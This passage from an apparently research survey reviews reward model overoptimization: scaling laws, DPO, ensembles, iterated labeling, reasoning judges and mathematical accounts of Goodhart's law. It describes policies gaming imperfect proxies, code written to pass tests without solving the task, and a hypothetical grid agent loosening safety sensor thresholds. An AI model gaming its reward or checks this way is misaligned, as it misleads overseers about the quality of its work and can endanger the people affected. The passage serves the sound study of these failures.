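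Gao and colleagues interpreted the results by first supposing that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise. If the gold score and the noise vary equally, each extra point of proxy score comes with half a point of gold score on average. Noise of this kind can slow the gains but can't reverse them, because the expected gold score never falls as the proxy score rises. The team attributed the reversal mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may usually be better in ordinary data, and a proxy that has learned to favor length will keep rewarding it after it stops helping.

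### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks, and the policy could move further before reaching them. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxies grew. Because β appears in an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises its height from 1.8 to 2.2.

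More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients varied less smoothly with the amount of data than with reward model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on four times as many new comparisons helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This was surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less. Two sizes are very little evidence for a claim about all sizes, as the team acknowledged.

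Best-of-n reached the same quality as reinforcement learning with far less KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this with human judges. At equal average reward, people rated the two kinds of policy about equally, but the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to different quality under different methods, so "stop at 10 nats" would be useless as a general rule.

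Finally, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. Policies trained with different penalties all lay on the same curve of gold score against distance, and a stronger penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on it. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. This weakens the usual justification for the penalty, since stopping the run in time could give the same quality. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend on their settings, which were mostly defaults.

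### Policies trained without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data with DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They ran each method at seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against the human-written ones.

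Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Under the looser settings, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then declined. IPO declined less than the other two, and at 6.9 billion parameters it declined little or not at all.

This is a useful check on Gao and colleagues' findings because the training method, model family, task and judge were all different. The data still support a rise and then a fall in win rate as d increases, but they don't settle which formula describes the curve. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula.

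The 1B model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was much more robust. In DPO, one network serves as both policy and implicit reward model, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the reward model. The result may therefore reflect the previously observed benefit of a larger reward model rather than contradict the finding that policy size makes no difference.

DPO overoptimizes even though it never uses a reward model to score unfamiliar outputs. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate why with a question that has three possible answers and a dataset of two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. DPO's loss is then lowest when the policy treats those two answers alike. The policy can do this by splitting its probability evenly between them, or by giving almost all of it to the third answer, which no labeler saw. Real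 datasets cover a tiny part of all possible text, so many different policies can achieve a low loss, and training can drift toward answers about which the labels contain no information.

DPO tends to make answers longer, so length was an obvious possible cause of the decline in win rates. The team added a length correction to the 2.8B runs, but win rates still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

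### Asking several reward models at once

If a policy scores well by exploiting one reward model's mistakes, using several reward models should help. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the scores.

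The method of combining the five models' scores can change which answer wins. Suppose four models score an answer at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and the fifth wrongly gives it 5.0. Its average is 2.6, which beats a second answer that all five correctly score at 2.2. The second answer wins if answers are ranked by their lowest score, 2.2 to 1.9. It also wins under the variance penalty, which lowers the first answer's score to about 1.9 at the strength the team mostly used (0.5).

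The set-up otherwise followed Gao and colleagues, with openly available models: a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate the disagreement among real labelers. They reproduced the earlier trends for reward-model size and amount of data. With clean labels, they had trouble observing overoptimization in best-of-n, even at 12,500 samples (8.4 nats), but it appeared with noisy labels. Gao and colleagues had seen it with clean labels, so label accuracy alone doesn't determine where the peak falls.

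For best-of-n, using either the lowest score or the variance penalty eliminated the decline, but using the plain average did not when labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model on clean labels, and up to about 75% higher on noisy ones. Under PPO, the two cautious methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered quality considerably. So the KL penalty can be more useful than Gao and colleagues' result implies, at least when combined with another method.

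Other researchers have had less success with ensembles. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), training against the ensemble's lowest score overoptimized just as ordinary PPO did. The test used a gold model based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, much smaller proxies, and about 20,000 comparisons. The paper promotes a rival method, the only one tested whose gold score kept rising, so there was little incentive to tune the ensemble. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that an ensemble failed when each member had made only one pass over its training data, and that at least three passes were necessary. This sensitivity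 is stronger evidence because the paper is sympathetic to ensembles.

The likely weakness of ensembles is that their members share mistakes. Coste and colleagues' five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels. If the labels are biased toward long answers, all five models will be too, so the variance among their scores will be small and even the lowest score will be too high. Ensembles protect against errors that the members make independently, and the share of such errors probably varies between datasets, which would explain the mixed record.

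### Fresh labels, round after round

The early advice was to keep collecting labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what this should achieve. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and suppose that distances add up and the coefficients stay the same. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

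R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Under the formula, k rounds raise the score by βd log k compared with a single round. The peak becomes k times as high and occurs at k times the distance, so four rounds would quadruple the best achievable score. Gao and colleagues did not expect this to continue indefinitely, and they had not tested the assumptions.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment for four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their proxies had 70 or 160 million. They used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the pairs, and the team trained a new reward model. They repeated nearly every condition with eight random seeds.

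Repeating the process helped greatly. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy moved past about 200 nats. When training restarted each time from the original supervised model, scores stayed positive even at such distances by the fourth round. But the improvement leveled off after about three rounds, well short of a fourfold gain, and some overoptimization remained whatever the team did.

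Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons was worse but still far better than stopping after one round. The first round had also used 1,000 comparisons, so when the labels were collected must matter independently of how many there were.

Results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original supervised model was the most reliable. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst, with average gold scores never rising above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Once a policy had overoptimized, better reward models couldn't correct it, partly because its answers had become too uniform for new ones to turn up in training. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies gave steady improvement, but still failed on the seeds that had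 overoptimized most.

Wolf and colleagues' result doesn't quite refute the formula. Gao and colleagues imagined many short rounds, each ending before it did damage, whereas every round in this experiment ran for 6,000 PPO steps, long enough to pass the peak. Still, the formula assumes that each round builds on the last, and in practice that was the fragile approach. The early claim about labeling during training still holds, but new labels are better at preventing damage than at repairing it.

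### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Reward models get a steadily larger share of comparisons right as model size and training data increase. Researchers care about this accuracy because they assume that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Gao and colleagues found weak support for a similar assumption, since proxy reward models with equal losses on held-out comparisons tended to hold up equally well when policies were optimized against them.

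Later results are less encouraging. Of the five reward models Coste and colleagues examined individually, the one with the worst held-out loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. Rafailov and colleagues found no visible relationship between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and win rate among models of the same size.

The clearest example is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which studies language-model judges that give their verdicts in text. Some judges answered "A" or "B" immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The task was creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, ranked by readers' votes. It labeled stories for judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and those judges then supplied the preferences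 for training policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using DPO with online labels.

On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak. The average difference at the peak was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67% on the usual Elo scale. Each setting had only one run, so the individual gaps are uncertain. Only five of the eight were clearly above zero, even when the team considered just the randomness in the matches.

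Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains. In one run, with policy and judge both at 4 billion parameters, the policy peaked at 803 Elo and fell to 501 by the end. The gold model would prefer the peak version to the final one about 85% of the time. A policy trained by a judge of the same kind that had no special training finished at 542, so in this run training the judge led to a worse final policy.

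Among the reasoning judges, a more accurate judge could also produce a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3%. A plausible explanation is that the extra accuracy came from patterns peculiar to the human-written stories, which misled the judge once a policy began to write differently, but the researchers did not establish this.

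The experiments also did not isolate the effect of reasoning. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so either the reasoning or the training method could explain the difference in results. The gold model was itself an answer-only judge from the same family, Qwen3, and may have had similar preferences to the answer-only proxies. When a much larger Qwen3 model compared the best policies in two settings, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The results support the conclusion that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor way to choose a judge for training, but they don't settle whether judges should write out their reasoning.

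Some of the older findings held up better in these experiments. Using a larger judge still helped. Among answer-only judges, the 14B version trained the best 4B policy, so the benefit extended to judges larger than the policy. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B.

The finding that larger policies overoptimize no sooner than smaller ones looks less secure. When Raychev and colleagues trained four policies against a 4B reasoning judge, the two smallest were still near their best at the end of training, around step 460. The 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the 8B policy around step 130. The 8B policy reached the highest peak but started to decline earliest, as one would expect if stronger policies find a judge's weaknesses faster. Gao and colleagues used a different algorithm and measured KL divergence instead of training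 steps, so both results could be right, but the earlier finding is no longer safe to rely on.

Constraining the policy less tightly to the starting model helped in these runs. The lowest β tested, 0.002, gave the highest gold score, and the highest, 0.1, gave the lowest. This is consistent with a peak in gold score, because the policies in that sweep, all trained against an answer-only judge, may not have reached it. But a high β can prevent a policy from making much of the improvement possible with a given judge.

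### How far to trust the gold model

A gold model is a reward model like the others, only larger. Gao and colleagues printed the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000, it selected a rambling answer about a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" in the road, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The gold model, whose scores stand in for the truth in these experiments, rated nonsense above the right answer. One riddle is weak evidence about averages over many prompts, but it shows that gold scores can be wrong.

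The gold model learned from people's judgments of fairly ordinary answers. A policy that has moved 100 nats from its starting point writes text that is unfamiliar to both the gold model and the proxy, so the falling part of each curve, which is the most interesting result, depends on the gold model's least reliable scores. The human ratings from 2020 are valuable because they show that people also saw quality fall, although the ratings can't confirm where the simulated curves place the peak.

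Gold and proxy models may also share flaws, because they often come from the same family of language models and the proxies learn from the gold model's labels. Where both are wrong in the same way, the policy can exploit the error and the gold score will go up. Raychev and colleagues found a likely case in one setting, where 94% of the stories written by the answer-only policy at its peak began with the same line, yet the gold model still rated that policy highly. A person who read twenty of those stories would have noticed the repetition. Overoptimization therefore probably begins sooner than simulations of this kind indicate, though nobody has measured how much sooner.

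These experiments also leave out the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their experiment, which covers only the gap between the reward model and the labels. If labelers approve of answers that only look right, a reward model that copies their judgments perfectly will train a policy to produce such answers, and scores from a gold model built from the same judgments will show steady improvement.

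The largest policy in any of these experiments had only 8 billion parameters, and Wolf and colleagues' had 410 million. The evidence on how policy size matters is thin and partly contradictory, so extending the curves to frontier models would be guesswork. Gao and colleagues' policies found the proxy's errors only through trial and selection, and were too weak to work out how the reward model behaved and deliberately manipulate it. The team thought that more capable systems might one day do so, and that the formulas might then no longer hold.

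## Mathematical accounts of why the gains stop

If overoptimization affected only small reward models, frontier developers could largely ignore it, but if it happens whenever somebody optimizes an imperfect measure, bigger models can at best postpone it. Economists call the general idea Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Researchers who have tried to prove versions of this law have found that whether overoptimization occurs depends heavily on the measure's errors.

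### Independent noise

In the noise model that Gao and colleagues started from, the proxy score is U = V + X, where V is an output's true quality and X is an independent error. If both are normal and centered on zero, the expected quality of an output with proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average proxy score of about 3.5 but an average quality of only about 1.8. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this the winner's curse, an economics term for the tendency of auction winners to have overestimated the item. Drawing more samples still helps. With 1,000 outputs, the average proxy score of the highest-scoring one is about 4.6 and its average quality about 2.3.

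El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that under such noise the correlation between proxy and quality among the top-scoring outputs falls toward zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on quality but kept the two jointly normal. If quality has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, expected quality is still a straight line in the proxy score, with slope (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). It therefore either rises all the way or, if a + c is negative, falls from the start. Models of this type cannot reproduce the human ratings from 2020, which rose and then fell.

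*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "regressional Goodhart" for the disappointment that comes from an imperfect correlation. The reversal that Gao and colleagues blamed on unfamiliar outputs is an example of "extremal Goodhart," in which optimization goes beyond the range where the correlation holds.

### Errors with heavy tails

An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a large value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average proxy reward, however high, while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point.

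A policy can raise its average proxy reward with little KL divergence by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that the starting policy makes an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A new policy that makes such errors 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises the average proxy reward by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. A policy that makes errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs gains just as much with a divergence of about 0.002 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, even the 1% policy would have a KL divergence of roughly 5,000 nats.

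Average quality hardly changes, because 99% of the outputs are the same as before and the rest are no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although quality only fails to improve and does not get worse. A KL penalty does little to prevent it, because the policy barely differs from the starting model. The proof shows only that such policies exist, and the team thought ordinary training was more likely to produce a policy that differs greatly from the starting model, in which case quality might still improve.

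Selecting outputs can also backfire when errors have heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, proxy and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. By their rule of thumb, even with a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and quality, keeping less than the top 14% of outputs may be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1%, about as selective as best-of-100, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

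Heavy-tailed error can explain why quality rises and then falls, but only back to the starting level. If error is independent of quality, a better output is at least as likely as a worse one to get a high proxy score, so selection can't push average quality below where it began. The collapsed policies that Huang and colleagues trained wrote summaries without spaces between the words, which were surely worse than the starting model's, so some other kind of error must have contributed.

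Real reward models also don't appear to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous case. The team then searched for the strings the 7B model scores highest, and the best one they found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary text. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original model, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. A better search might find higher-scoring strings, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of that length.

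### Errors concentrated on bad outputs

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. But Gao and colleagues had seen quality fall. The most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, so that high proxy scores come disproportionately from bad outputs. Kwa's team acknowledged that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

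*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a very small example of such dependence. A model produces a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The proxy ranks the good answer above the mediocre one but gives the bad one the highest score of all. Under best-of-n, the results would be:

| Samples (n) | Good answer chosen | Bad answer chosen |
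|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% |
| 5 | 88% | 10% |
| 20 | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% |

Best-of-n sampling eliminates the mediocre answer after a few samples, but finds the bad one as the number of samples grows. The proxy would look accurate on ordinary outputs. A better reward model might make the flaw rarer, which would postpone the decline. If the bad answer were 100 times rarer, best-of-100 would choose the good answer 98% of the time, but best-of-20,000 would choose it only 2% of the time. This is the most plausible reason why larger reward models had later and higher peaks in the simulations, but it doesn't identify a size at which the decline would disappear.

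Heavy selection on a proxy can fail even if its errors don't favor bad outputs on average. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with variance 1. Errors have variance 4 for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality and are zero for all others. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But a score above 4 is more than 500 times as likely to come from a middling output with a large positive error as from an excellent output, so heavy selection yields outputs of middling quality.

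The effect also appears without a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. When a learned reward was used to choose among the samples, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. Accuracy kept rising with a more pessimistic selection rule.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every output, yet does no harm because it ranks them all correctly. Khalaf and colleagues call the decline inevitable in their abstract, but their theorem also allows the true reward to rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise.

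That list is incomplete because the theorem omits a condition. According to the theorem, quality changes direction at most once as n grows, for any bounded true reward. This requires that quality also change direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose answers are good if their proxy scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a good answer 40% of the time at n = 1, 60% at n = 4, 5% at n = 50 and 99% at n = 5,000. A developer who sees quality improve or decline therefore can't be certain that the trend will continue as n grows.

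### Proxies that nobody can game

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues looked for proxies that are safe under any amount of optimization. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, and unhackable otherwise.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, a reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both of the other rooms.

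Once policies can choose at random, almost no proxy reward is unhackable, meaning that a change of policy that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward. Suppose three answers have true values of 10, 6 and 0, and the proxy scores them 10, 4 and 0. The proxy ranks the answers correctly. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 6 in true value and 4 on the proxy, while one that flips a coin between the best and worst answers averages 5 on both. Switching to the coin flip therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all such policies, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. The same holds among policies that are already close to optimal. Useful exceptions always exist when the set of possible policies is finite.

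A learned reward model is therefore almost certainly hackable, whatever its size, but training may never find the harmful change. In the example with three answers, best-of-n picks the best answer more often as n grows, and quality never falls. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking. Their theorem rules out a blanket guarantee of safety, but it doesn't predict the curves seen in experiments.

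The proposed remedy is to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimization. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a rule for stopping early that provably prevents any decline. In experiments on small simulated environments, the rule prevented a decline every time, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

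### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They reduce preference learning to a problem of selection:

1. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
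2. Labelers compare M pairs of responses. Whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt that will come later.
3. A prompt arrives and makes each response relevant with probability p.
4. The starting policy picks a relevant response without any information about rewards, so it earns μ on average.
5. The trained policy sees the comparisons and the prompt before it picks. Its KL divergence from the starting policy can be at most K.

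Aouad and colleagues proved that the trained policy's average gain over μ can't exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The smaller of two limits applies, one from the KL budget and one from the data, and each has its own short proof.

The proof for the KL budget uses the fact that the starting policy's reward is normally distributed. Raising the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, so a budget of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The rising part of Gao and colleagues' fitted curves has roughly this square-root shape.

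The limit from the data depends on how many relevant responses labelers have compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. Because rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any other response, so the average reward for choosing one is only μ. The policy can't do better than the best relevant response that labelers have compared. The highest of N normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the case where all the compared responses are poor and the policy falls back on an average one.

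If 1% of responses are relevant to any one prompt (p = 0.01), the ceilings are:

| Comparisons (M) | Highest possible gain | KL budget needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 3.0 nats |
| 10,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 nats |
| 100,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats |

Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 14%. Doubling the ceiling from 3.9σ would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

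The bound is also reasonably tight. If labelers compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, they reveal the full ranking of that set, and a policy that uses this ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large. The bound also holds for noisy labels if they follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and a policy can still achieve a gain of the same order.

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget in proportion to log(pM), so that ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and they warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. Their bound explains why quality would plateau, but explaining a decline requires a further assumption. The proxy in their proof scores each response at its expected reward given the labels, so any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward,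 and optimizing further against the proxy can't lower expected quality. Quality falls only if the reward model scores some responses higher than the labels justify, as real reward models do.

### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than twice the size of any gold model in the simulations described earlier. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs per prompt. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding new prompts each time. They recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n achieved on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They also tried an idealized version of reinforcement learning, which reweights the same sampled responses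 without training a policy.

With clean labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak score across all three proxy sizes and both optimization methods. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Adding noise that flipped about a third of the labels reduced the variation explained by the √(log M) curve to about 95 to 96%.

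These results are strong evidence that gains grow much more slowly than √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Under log M, every doubling of the data adds the same amount, and under √(log M) each doubling adds a little less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) with clean labels (99.0%) and slightly better with noisy ones. The statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

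The good fit is also weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. The constants a and b were free, so the experiment didn't test the height of the ceiling. Taken literally, the selection model would predict no gain at all, because none of the responses to the 128 new prompts had appeared in a comparison. The proxies had learned general features of good answers, which the theory represents only crudely, through p. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed for any of the four prompts that the team examined, and had a longer tail of low scores. Finally, the advice about the KL budget would need a separate test, because it concerns the location of the peak and the fits concern its height.

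### What changes in frontier training

A frontier training run breaks several of the assumptions behind the ceiling, and in most cases this makes more improvement possible.

Developers can collect some labels during training, asking for comparisons of the current policy's responses to the prompts that matter most. In the selection model, this raises p. If every compared response were relevant, 100,000 comparisons would support a gain of 4.9σ, up from 3.9σ at p = 0.01. Achieving the same increase at p = 0.01 would take a hundred times as much data. The ceiling would still grow just as slowly as more comparisons were added.

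The assumption of independent rewards matters more. In the selection model, a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared, but a labeler who prefers an accurate summary to an inaccurate one also gives information about millions of other summaries. If quality depended on a modest number of features that the reward model could recognize, enough comparisons would reveal how much each feature matters, and the data would no longer limit the gain. The KL budget still would, since the proof of that limit doesn't assume that responses are independent. The slow growth in the experiment suggests that real rewards aren't that simple, at least for proxies of up to 4 billion parameters.

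Neither limit holds for verifiable rewards. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a program can check the answer. The reward is 1 or 0, with a standard deviation σ of about 0.01. A policy that produced only the successful attempts would raise the average reward from almost 0 to 1, a gain of about 100σ, at a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the original policy. The formula for normal rewards would cap the gain at 4.3σ. The check needs no human comparisons, so M doesn't limit the gain either. But if the check has flaws, its errors are likely to be concentrated on bad outputs, such as code written to pass a test without solving the problem, and quality can fall as it does with a learned reward.

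The selection model also treats an answer as a single choice, while frontier models increasingly act over many steps. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a related model in which a highly capable agent pursues whatever outcome its proxy scores highest. They define a catastrophe as doing much worse than an agent that knows nothing about its environment. In one of their examples, a coding agent for an electricity grid earns reward for reducing outages, so it loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. An incompetent agent would probably do little damage, because nobody would accept its code.

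Their theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain about what people want. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, divided by the chance that the agent can bring about a given outcome. If most outcomes are unattainable, the proxy must also correctly score a long list of fallback outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues suggest might run to millions or billions. The calculation has the same weakness as the one by Aouad and colleagues, since it assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund's team extended it to groups of similar outcomes, but an agent still can't learn anything about one group from another.

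The result is more hopeful for less capable agents. Under mild conditions, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization together do better than no optimization, however little information the designer can provide. The proof shows that this amount exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

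## How many labels are needed, when, and from whom

In the early experiments, labelers made from 700 comparisons for a simulated robot to about 65,000 for Reddit summaries. These counts are hard to compare because each team set its own standard for how many were enough.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (2017) | 700 | Close to training on the true score |
| Backflip (2017) | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
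| Atari games (2017) | 5,500 | From failure to better than the true score, depending on the game |
| Text style (2019) | 5,000 | Labelers preferred the text to that of the untuned model 86–88% of the time |
| Summaries (2019) | 60,000 | Accurate summaries, mostly copied from the source |
| Summaries (2020) | 64,832 | A reward model nearly as accurate as one person |

On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as the same number of synthetic labels to equally useful. Policies trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained on the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behavior that usually comes just before success.

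The label counts for Atari are less impressive. On Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, training on 3,300 synthetic labels came close to training on the true score, but no number of labels the team tried was enough on Breakout or Space Invaders. A set of human labels often did only as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels never cleared the first level, perhaps because one or two seconds of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the true score, because contractors rewarded any progress toward passing a car, while the game rewards only the pass.

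For text style, Ziegler and colleagues found that 20,000 labels were barely better than 5,000. Labelers preferred the 5,000-label model's text to the 20,000-label model's 48% of the time for cheerfulness and 47% for description. Each label picked the best of four continuations, so 5,000 labels contain up to 15,000 pairwise comparisons. The team also ran a mock task with a stricter standard, using a classifier in place of people. A smaller model needed 20,000 to 60,000 labels to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. This suggests that more than 5,000 labels may be needed to get the most out of a task, even when 5,000 are enough to please labelers.

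The 2019 summarization results don't show how many labels summarization needs. On Reddit posts, the model trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 15,000 in 79% of comparisons but beat the one trained with 30,000 in only 40%. On news articles the pattern was reversed, and it beat the 30,000-label model in 62% of comparisons and the 15,000-label model in 47%. Each model came from a single training run, and differences between runs probably explain much of the inconsistency.

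### What a label costs

Christiano and colleagues argued that reducing the number of labels further would gain little, because computing already cost about as much as labor. Training on an Atari game took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. Labeling 5,000 pairs of clips took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, so even free labels would only have cut the total from about $61 to $25.

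Three years later, each label took far more work. The 2017 contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues reported thousands of labeler hours for their training set, and even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison. Reinforcement learning for their larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. At assumed prices of $15 per labeler hour and $2 per GPU-hour, 2,000 hours of labeling would cost $30,000 and the computing about $15,000. The two costs would still be of the same order of magnitude, though the total would have grown several hundredfold since 2017.

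Whether the 2017 argument applies today depends on who does the labeling. If a specialist charges $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each comparison, 5,000 comparisons cost $50,000, and halving the number is worth considerable effort. If another AI model does the labeling, each label uses compute, and a clever way of choosing what to label can use more compute than it saves. The argument was sound for quick judgments of short clips, but it doesn't show that labels are now cheap enough in general.

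### More data and larger reward models

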